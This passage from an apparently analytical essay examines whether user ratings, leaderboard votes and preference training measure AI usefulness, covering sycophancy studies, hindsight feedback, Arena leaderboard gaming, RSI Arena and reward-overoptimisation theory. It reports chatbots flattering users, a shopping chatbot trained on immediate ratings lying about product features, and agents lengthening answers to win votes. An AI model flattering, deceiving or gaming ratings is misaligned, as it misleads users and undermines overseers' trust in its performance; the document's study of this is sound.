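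Misjudgements like these also occur outside programming. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared the time and effort that one group predicted for 24 simple tasks with what another group needed. People overestimated how much AI would help. The METR trial is more troubling because its developers still held the wrong belief after hours of experience, whereas the people in this study were only making predictions.

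### The assistant that programmers liked least

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied whether programmers prefer the AI assistants that help them most. They assigned each of 243 programmers, mostly computer science students, to one of seven assistants or to none. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some assistants suggested code as the programmer typed, and others answered questions in a chat window.

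The models are now obsolete, but few other experiments have collected both preferences and performance for several assistants. The table's time and helpfulness columns combine the typing and chat versions of three models. Programmers without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Time saved per task | Suggestions accepted while typing | Chat answers copied from | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
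| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | −10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers preferred the smaller of two CodeLlama models by every measure, although only the larger one saved them time. The study concludes that preferences do not correlate with performance, but its evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The mismatch appears only between the two CodeLlama models, since GPT-3.5, the third model tested, saved the most time and was also the best liked. The larger CodeLlama model's time saving was not statistically reliable, and neither was its lower acceptance rate compared with the smaller one. No assistant clearly increased the number of tasks that people completed.

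The programmers' comments suggest why they disliked the larger model. Over half of those who used its typing suggestions complained that it ignored the context, for example by suggesting code in the wrong programming language. Its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. That wait is annoying and much easier to notice than a minute saved on a six-minute task, especially for someone who has used only one assistant and never done the same task without it.

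Whether programmers kept a suggestion was a better guide to a model's usefulness than whether they accepted it, because they often accept a suggestion just to look at it properly and then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the program 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama model survived more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama model, which matches the time savings.

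Users may also form an opinion of a model before they use it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) measured people's views of a model's usefulness and intelligence before and after they worked with it, and used GPT-5 to score the work they produced. The users' evaluations reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. This conclusion depends on GPT-5's scores measuring performance fairly, and AI judges have their own biases.

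### Advice that people like and others pay for

In these programming studies, the rater was also the person most harmed by a mistake. A mistake in advice about a quarrel may instead harm the other person involved.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

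Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored, on a seven-point scale, after supportive replies than after critical ones.

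| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Quality rating of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Participant's own conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants gave higher marks to the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change. In relative terms, the supportive replies scored 9% to 15% higher for quality, while willingness to repair the relationship fell by 10% to 28%. Participants also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were more likely to want its advice again. The replies also affected what participants wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read supportive replies apologised or admitted fault in a letter, compared with three quarters of those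 who had read critical ones.

The third experiment also fills a gap in the research on raters' preference for agreement, because its participants judged replies about their own behaviour. They liked supportive replies, but not overwhelmingly.

It is less certain that the supportive replies did harm in that experiment. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable, regardless of who was right. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had probably done nothing wrong, and for them the critical chatbot may have given the worse advice. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because many outsiders had judged the person to be at fault.

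The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so the differences combine the effect of support with the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer experiment in which 1,400 American adults were assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks, on topics such as neglecting sleep, ending a friendship and refusing to help someone. Over time, the sycophantic chatbot made dealing with people feel more effortful and less satisfying, an effect that people rating the first session could not have taken into account.

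These effects matter only if people act on what chatbots tell them, and many seem to. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice about their health, careers and relationships.

### Ratings before and after regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, used AI classifiers to look for similar problems in 1.5 million real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They searched for conversations where the chatbot might lead someone to false beliefs about reality, make moral judgements on their behalf, or take over personal decisions and actions that should reflect their own values. For example, some users asked for the exact wording of every message to a romantic partner and seemed to send it unchanged.

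The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than the overall average.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Some had been persuaded that they were victims of a conspiracy, and most of these users continued to believe it. Users who had acted on the chatbot's judgement or sent its words as their own gave ratings well below average, and many had come back to say they regretted it.

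This contrast suggests that users give lower ratings once they recognise harm, but the method partly produces the contrast. Sharma and colleagues could detect these harms only when the user mentioned them in the same conversation, and a user who writes that a message ruined a relationship is unlikely to give a thumbs up. Someone who sent a similar message and regretted it without saying so would still count as a satisfied user.

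The comparison with the average also doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who ask a chatbot to settle a quarrel may be easier to please than people who ask it to fix a broken program, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across different subjects. The high ratings show that the risky behaviour did not put these users off, but they may have liked the conversations for other reasons.

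### Hindsight feedback

If people judge advice more accurately after seeing its results, one solution is to collect their ratings then. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this method, called hindsight feedback, with chatbots that advise shoppers.

They scored each shopping decision 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. A suitable product scored the lowest price at which the shopper could have met the requirement, divided by the price paid, so the best buy scored 1 and a suitable product at twice the necessary price scored 0.5.

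Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture, and the shop has none. An honest chatbot says so, and the shopper leaves with a score of 0. A dishonest one claims that a certain model has 8K. If the shopper is 90% sure that this is true and the price is the best available, the expected score is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

The shopper will probably be pleased with the chatbot and rate its lie highly, at 0.8 compared with 0 for the honest answer. When the television arrives without 8K, the lie's actual score is −1, so ratings given after delivery favour the honest answer, which still scores 0.

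The early rating fails because it depends on what the shopper believes, and the chatbot can change that belief without changing the television. An evaluator who has seen the result doesn't have to predict it, so a false promise no longer raises the rating.

Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and bad advice could hurt people in the meantime. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the consequences. A language model played the shopper and made a decision, and the simulation then showed what the shopper would have learned after buying. The evaluator rated the chatbot only after seeing this. Liang and colleagues argue that this method reduces the incentive to mislead, even when the simulation contains errors, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed.

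The researchers trained one version of a small chatbot on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings. A larger language model produced both sets of ratings in place of human raters. They then recruited 200 people for a shopping experiment, half for each version. Participants received a product requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. Returns counted as regret.

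| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots looked equally good on the first ratings, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. Shoppers who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored slightly worse on average than if they had bought nothing, although with about 100 people the true average could be zero, the same as buying nothing.

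This was a favourable test for hindsight because the important consequence was a single fact that the experimenters could reveal at once. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simulation will be harder when consequences unfold over many stages. It would be difficult to simulate how a reply about a friendship would affect both friends a year later.

Even in the shop, participants saw only part of the outcome. Those who didn't buy anything learned nothing new, so a shopper whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a bargain would have had no reason to lower the rating. Hindsight can also make ratings unfair. If a doctor recommends the safest treatment and the patient has a rare reaction, a rater who sees only that result may mark down good advice because the patient was unlucky.

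Even in hindsight, raters can miss harm to other people. The man who left his sister off the guest list may still be pleased a year later that he had a quiet party. His rating would change only if he learned how she felt and cared about it.

### When a quick rating is a good guide

In the shopping experiment, participants' first ratings had a clear positive correlation with the score of the decision for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but no clear correlation for the other chatbot. The raters came from the same pool and the tasks were the same, so the difference probably came from the chatbots. When a chatbot tells the truth about its products, a shopper's first impression contains information about whether the purchase will turn out well.

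Quick ratings also seem to work better when people see the result before they rate. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined about 5,000 rated conversations with assistants that guide people through recipes and home repairs. Users who never started a task gave an average rating of 3.05 out of 5, those who started one gave 3.84, and those who finished gave 4.17. Part of this difference may come from impatient users, who both give up and leave bad ratings. But people who finish a recipe also know whether the instructions worked.

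In the same study, three outside annotators read the conversations and rated them from the user's point of view. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another but at only 0.24 with the users' own. The annotators were fairly reliable, but what they agreed on was largely something other than the users' experience. They couldn't see from a transcript how the cooking went, such as whether a sauce curdled. For tasks like these, a designer may learn something from one hurried rating by the cook that careful outsiders can't provide.

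Some people would object to treating satisfaction only as a predictor of value, since being satisfied is good for a person. A developer who spends 119 comfortable minutes on a task instead of 100 exhausting ones may have made a sensible choice. Some developers in METR's first trial said working with AI took less effort, and many continued to use Cursor afterwards. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and it had to estimate people's salaries. Still, a benefit that people would pay for should count even if it saves no time.

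This objection is right about comfort, so a slower developer is not necessarily worse off. But the developers in the first trial believed that the tool was saving them time as well. Some might have chosen differently had they known that it was taking them an extra 19 minutes. Their satisfaction is part of the tool's value, but it doesn't show whether they would have accepted the delay. It also leaves out anyone else who was waiting for the work.

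## Reading a contest score as a measure of value

The BASALT organisers needed their scores only to pick a winner, but people often use rankings for more than that. Suppose a clinic manager chooses the chatbot at the top of a public leaderboard to answer patients' questions. The manager is treating votes by the leaderboard's visitors as evidence of how much the chatbot will help patients, and the organisers' argument does not support that inference.

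The step can still be reasonable if four things are true. Patients must ask much the same questions as the visitors did. The visitors must notice and care about what patients need from an answer. They must judge as carefully as someone who will act on the answer. The qualities that won the visitors' votes must still go together with good advice after developers start trying to win them.

### Arena and its customers

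The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, formerly LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that people had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026. The company then had annualized revenue of $100 million from AI Evaluations, which sells detailed analyses of its users' feedback to AI developers and other businesses. IT之家 (2026) reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January, and that it claimed tens of millions of visitors a month.

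Developers use Arena to improve their models as well as to rank them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the codename "summit" before releasing it. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* lists feedback on how to improve models among the things AI labs need from the company. So entrants do try to build what the voters will prefer, as the BASALT organisers thought entrants should.

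Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has publicly treated votes as a measure of value. Mexico Business News' *LMArena Hits US$1.7 Billion Valuation After Series A Round* (2026) quotes him as saying that measuring the "real utility" of AI requires putting it in the hands of real users, and that LMArena does "exactly this". He has a point, since visitors ask their own questions and know what they wanted. But they usually vote soon after reading the answers, before they have had a chance to use them.

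Arena also calls itself a neutral third party, but much of its income comes from companies whose models it ranks. This is a good reason to look closely at how it produces its scores, though it doesn't show that Arena favours its customers.

### What visitors ask and how they judge

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development. The overall ranking closely matched the rankings for some topics, such as home maintenance (rank correlation above 0.93), but was a much weaker guide to data processing (0.60). None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. A company that used the overall ranking to choose a model for spreadsheet work could easily have overlooked those three.

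Many visitors seem to have been trying out the models without needing an answer. They asked 205 times, in almost the same words, how many r's are in "strawberry". More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons, where a careless choice did them no harm.

Carelessness matters more when one answer is wrong. Jung and colleagues had two AI models check the answers to mathematical problems and kept the 2,143 comparisons on which the models agreed. When only one of the two answers was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. That is far better than guessing, but not reliable enough for calculations such as taxes and discount rates, which were among those where voters chose the wrong answer.

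On political questions, the result may depend on who is voting. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive votes between an answer that took a side and one that set out several views. The answer that took a side won 54% of them, which is too close to half to show a preference. A different group of voters might well have favoured different sides, changing the score without any change in the models.

### Llama 4 Maverick

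In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and entered one of them, Maverick, on LMArena's leaderboard in a different version from the public one. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), that the entry was a customised model that Meta had optimised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the public version to the leaderboard and updated its rules.

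Meta had done what a contest entrant should do, which was to find out what the voters liked and build a model that gave them more of it. LMArena complained about the model's labelling. Leaderboard readers had a different problem. Many wanted to know how good a model they could download would be, but the score was for a different model.

Surge AI reports that the tuned version, when asked the time, replied with bulleted options, bold text and emoji, but no straight answer. The company sells human evaluation, so it has an interest in criticising Arena. It also says its staff disagreed with 52% of 500 votes they reviewed. That figure is weak evidence because careful raters often disagree too, but the reply about the time would serve almost anybody poorly.

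### Choosing the best of many versions

Meta had also tested many versions before choosing the public entry that took second place. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected comparisons from Arena between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google. Arena published a score only for a model that its developer released, so the public never saw the other versions' scores.

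Choosing the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's quality because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same small model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so Arena was right to reply that the gap was ordinary noise. But a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that noise. With errors of this size, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

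The two sides disagree about how long this advantage lasts. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they give the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the advantage disappears as new votes come in. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

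If voters prefer one version of a model, it will still tend to score higher after fresh votes have removed the effect of luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, so the higher-scoring one would be expected to win about 55% of votes between the two. That gap is larger than luck would usually produce, and if it reflects a real preference, more votes will confirm it.

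Arena sees this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is fair if "best" means the one people prefer. But if two versions give the same advice and one uses more bold text, voters may choose that one for its formatting. Arena's defence therefore supports using the score as a record of preference, but doesn't establish whether the chosen version is more useful. Willison made a related complaint about Arena's first response, arguing that letting companies hide their lower scores encourages them to game the system.

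Companies can also train on data they get from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. To measure the effect of training on such data, they trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training material that came from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
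|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, and an AI judge decided whether the copy or a rival model had answered better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Singh and colleagues conclude that the copies had adapted to Arena without improving in general. Arena replies that an AI judge's verdicts on a fixed set of prompts are weak evidence about its human votes.

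The experiment shows that training on Arena data improves a model's answers to Arena-style prompts, at least as rated by an AI judge. It is weaker evidence that the improvement had no real value. Training a model to answer people's questions could make it more helpful without teaching it more law or chemistry, and its MMLU score would then stay flat. Both sides also have a stake in the dispute. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena says it had tested more unreleased models for Cohere than for OpenAI or xAI.

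### A score that gave credit for corrected mistakes

A score can become a worse measure of value even if nobody tries to exploit it. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models that carry out tasks for users. The ranking relies partly on users' behaviour, such as whether they download the finished file or object to what the agent did. One of its measures, steerability, was supposed to show how well a model responds to a user's direction.

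Until 30 September 2026, that measure counted only whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. A model that made 20 mistakes in 100 turns and promptly fixed 18 would have scored 90%, while one that made two mistakes and fixed one would have scored 50%, although most people would rather work with the second. According to LMArena's changelog, a model got no credit for getting things right the first time. The new formula covers every turn that Arena can judge, and still counts repeated corrections more heavily than a single one.

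The old measure had a sensible purpose, and it may have worked reasonably well while all models needed frequent correction. The newest models needed correction less often, so the measure captured less and less of what made them good. Two weeks later, Arena found a similar fault in its score for command-line use, which had measured how quickly a model recovered from errors and gave no credit to a model that made none.

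### RSI Arena: ten models and their voters

*RSI Arena*, an experiment from October 2026, is the closest modern test of whether votes lead to better models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Ten AI agents each received the same base model from NVIDIA, which could continue a text but had not learned to act as an assistant. Each agent had to turn it into the best assistant it could, with six days, 1,000 hours of processor time and $300 for the agent's own running costs.

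The researchers then compared the ten resulting models with NVIDIA Instruct, the company's own assistant built from the same base model. They ran 20 benchmarks and measured each model's progress on a scale where 0 is the base model and 100 is NVIDIA Instruct, taking the median over 12 of the benchmarks. They also opened a voting site modelled on Chatbot Arena, online and at a conference on language models. After removing doubtful votes, such as those cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers, they kept 1,291.

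OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained the best model, which closed 76% of the gap on the benchmarks. After style control, the model's voter rating was 1,095, about level with NVIDIA Instruct's 1,094. Voter ratings and benchmark scores agreed fairly well across the ten models, with a rank correlation of 0.73 before style control and 0.72 after.

Voters also favoured longer answers, which won 72% of decisive votes. Their share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when the longer one was more than 6.7 times as long.

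The exceptions help explain why benchmarks and people disagree. The model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7% on a mathematics competition, against 21.7% for NVIDIA Instruct, but voters ranked it eighth of ten. It had learned to reason at great length before answering, which helps with hard mathematics. The voting site hid this reasoning. In 8.6% of the model's answers, the reasoning used up the space allowed, and the site had to prompt the model for a final answer. Voters often saw a short or forced answer.

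Benchmark scores could also mislead. One science test accepts only answers that end with a line in a set form. The model trained by Step 5 Preview left out that line in 1,504 of 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, less than it would have scored by guessing. A person reading the answers might have found many of them correct.

The benchmarks that agreed best with the voters used an AI judge to rate chat answers. The closest, WildBench, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the votes. These benchmarks are useful for predicting votes, but an AI judge may share the voters' preference for long answers, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the voters were right.

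### What changed after the agents saw the votes

In the second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons that involved its own model, including the questions, both answers and the votes. It then had three more days to improve the model. The researchers opened a second voting site with the ten new models and the unchanged NVIDIA Instruct. They measured progress by the gap between each model's style-adjusted score and NVIDIA Instruct's.

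The gap narrowed for eight of the ten models. The table omits two of these eight, whose gaps narrowed by about ten points. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so a lower score is safer.

| Agent that trained the model | Median answer, in tokens | Gap to NVIDIA Instruct | Change in benchmark progress | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | +4 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
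| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | +1 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | −18 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 269 → 375 | −156 → −96 | +3 | 31.4 → 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 358 → 382 | −113 → −68 | +3 | 43.6 → 36.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | +11 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | 0 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 335 → 322 | −69 → −83 | +4 | 1.2 → 0.3 |

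The count of eight is uncertain because all the gaps depend on NVIDIA Instruct's score. That model joined the first site late, and its score there could plausibly have been anywhere from 990 to 1,200. If the true score was 30 points lower than the estimate, only five models narrowed the gap. The gains at the top of the table are large enough that an error of that size would not erase them.

Changes in the human ratings had no clear relation to changes in the benchmark scores (rank correlation −0.19). With only ten models, any correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 could be chance. Most benchmark scores also hardly moved, so there was little variation for the ratings to correlate with. The result is consistent with a moderate relation in either direction.

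### More useful, or more attractive?

The best evidence that the votes led to something useful is the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Its first version typically answered in 61 tokens, or two or three sentences, and a fifth of its answers were under 150 characters. Many of those probably left out something the person needed. With longer answers, its expected share of votes against NVIDIA Instruct rose from about 23% to 45%, even after style control. The model also gave less help with harmful requests. According to their records, the agents also dealt with other real faults in their comparisons, including needless refusals, repetition and answers that broke off early.

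Length doesn't explain all the gains either. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points while its answers stayed the same length.

The same records also support the less flattering reading, because two agents could pursue votes without needing to know whether longer replies helped anyone. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its model's instructions and training answers to encourage longer replies. The other used a reward model to choose between versions, and by the agent's own measurement, that reward model predicted votes about as well as length alone.

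Such a strategy can raise a model's score more when votes are not adjusted for style. Without style control, the model trained by DeepSeek gained 305 points on NVIDIA Instruct, compared with 172 after the adjustment. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, rewrote 76 faulty answers from its comparisons and trained its model on the corrections, and the model's answers became much shorter. The model's benchmark progress rose from 76% to 87%, the best result in the experiment, but its score without style control fell from 21 points behind NVIDIA Instruct to 93 points behind. A contest scored on the raw votes would have ranked the DeepSeek-trained model above it.

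The experiment can't show how much of any gain came from the votes, because every agent received feedback and also had three more days to work. MiniMax M3.1 Flash was an accidental control, since it did not train on its comparisons, and its model still made the third-largest gain. Extra training time may therefore account for much of the improvement in the other models too.

The gains may have been more than cosmetic even though benchmark scores stayed flat, since more complete answers about a lease or a rash would raise few of those scores. Some of the losses are also weak evidence about usefulness. The MiniMax-trained model lost 18 points of progress largely because 1,435 of its 1,584 science answers did not end with the required line, compared with 80 in the first stage.

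The model's rise on StrongREJECT from 2.6 to 24.5 is harder to dismiss. The votes can't have caused it directly, since the model didn't train on them. But they didn't reveal it either, and the model's rating rose by 68 points over the same three days. A voter who asked it to explain a contract or plan a holiday would have had no reason to check how it would answer someone who wanted to hurt somebody.

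## What happens when an AI system is trained on rater judgement

When raters overlook a feature in a contest, someone may miss out on a prize, but in training the same oversight can change what the system does, because training keeps adjusting the system in whichever direction raises its rating. The system may also find ways to raise its rating that no earlier system had used. Ratings that were a good guide to finished systems can therefore be a bad target for training new ones.

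### How a good correlation breaks down

In the invented village house task, value depended on style and an unharmed village, while raters rewarded style and the tour. Suppose that among ordinary agents, an unharmed village and an attractive tour are correlated at 0.9, because a competent agent usually manages both. The covariance of rating and value is then 0.36 from style plus 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 from the village and the tour, which makes the correlation about 0.94. Raters who never looked at the village would still pick the more valuable of two results about 89% of the time.

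Now suppose that an agent can choose its own features. Its time and materials are limited, so effort spent on one feature is lost to the others. A simple way to write this limit is

x1² + x2² + x3² ≤ 1

The highest possible rating is 1.0, which the agent gets by putting 0.6 into style, 0 into the village and 0.8 into the tour. The value of this result is only 0.36. If the agent had put the 0.8 into the village instead, the value would have been 1.0.

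The correlation of 0.94 described the agents people already had. In the game, an agent can give a good tour whether or not it harms the village, and training on the rating gives it an incentive to separate the two. The 0.36 is also the correlation between rating and value when the features are unrelated. Once an agent can set each feature freely, the earlier correlation between features no longer helps, and the outcome depends on how closely the raters' weights match the true ones.

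Training can still do some good before it does harm. Suppose the agent starts at 0.5 on all three features and changes in whichever direction raises the rating fastest.

| Stage | Style | Village | Tour | Rating | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All effort in use | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Fully trained | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

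At first the agent has effort to spare, so it improves the house and the tour without neglecting the village. Once that runs out, it can raise its rating only by taking effort away from the village. A developer who watched only the rating would see steady progress throughout.

The correlation between reward and acceptability can also look good because the worst outputs are rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A faulty reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If the system hardly ever produces the third output, reward and acceptability are positively correlated, because the first output has a higher reward and higher acceptability than the second. But the third output has the highest reward, so strong training makes the system produce it increasingly often.

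### Goals that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general result about goals that omit some of what people value. In their model, people always want more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. The designer gives a machine a goal that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine pursues it as far as it can. If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could still trade some of that attribute for more of one included in the goal.

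The lowest level might be tolerable, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which it will not be. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact, for every level of utility.) The second is that some attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough. When both hold, pursuing the incomplete goal eventually pushes people's utility below any given level. The first condition tends to hold when each further improvement in an attribute brings people less benefit for the resources it uses.

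Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best arrangement is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality, the system will raise each to about 7.1. Diversity and well-being fall to zero, assuming they cannot go lower, and the total is about 14.1. A site that began with a healthy community could easily end up worse off.

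The theorem assumes that the goal ignores an attribute completely and never changes, and that the machine pursues it without limit. Raters seldom ignore an attribute completely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) points out that a goal can also respond to every attribute but in too simple a way, a case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did not model. In the village, partial attention helps a great deal. If half the raters weigh everything correctly and half make the original errors, an agent trained on their pooled rating reaches a value of 0.82 instead of 0.36.

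Small errors in a reward can sometimes have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task in which reaching the goal brings a high reward but then leaves the agent in an ordinary state for a long time. If the reward also gives slight credit for a step on the way, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying at that step forever. If raters like to see a Minecraft agent gathering wood, an agent trained on their judgements could, in principle, keep gathering wood and never build the house.

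### How much training is too much

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried to measure this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a large reward model in place of raters and treated its score, called the gold reward, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised answers to score highly on the smaller models and tracked how the gold reward changed.

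They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the system had moved from its starting point by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, here the system's answers before and after optimisation. The gold reward R followed these formulas:

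Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α determines the early gains, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation reduces them. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold reward would peak at 1.0 when the system picked the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 would lower the gold reward to 0.75, even though the small reward model would give the chosen answer a higher score.

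Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results well for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

Ordinary random error cannot explain the fall in quality. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. Expected quality then always rises with the score, but by less than the score does, and by half as much if the variances are equal. For quality to fall, the errors have to be worse than that, for example because extreme errors are too common. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) recounts a result in which optimisation becomes first useless and then harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extremes of true quality.

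*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. This suggests that a developer cannot solve the problem just by removing the best-known overweighted feature.

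Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far training should go for a given number of comparisons. They proved, in a simplified model, that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

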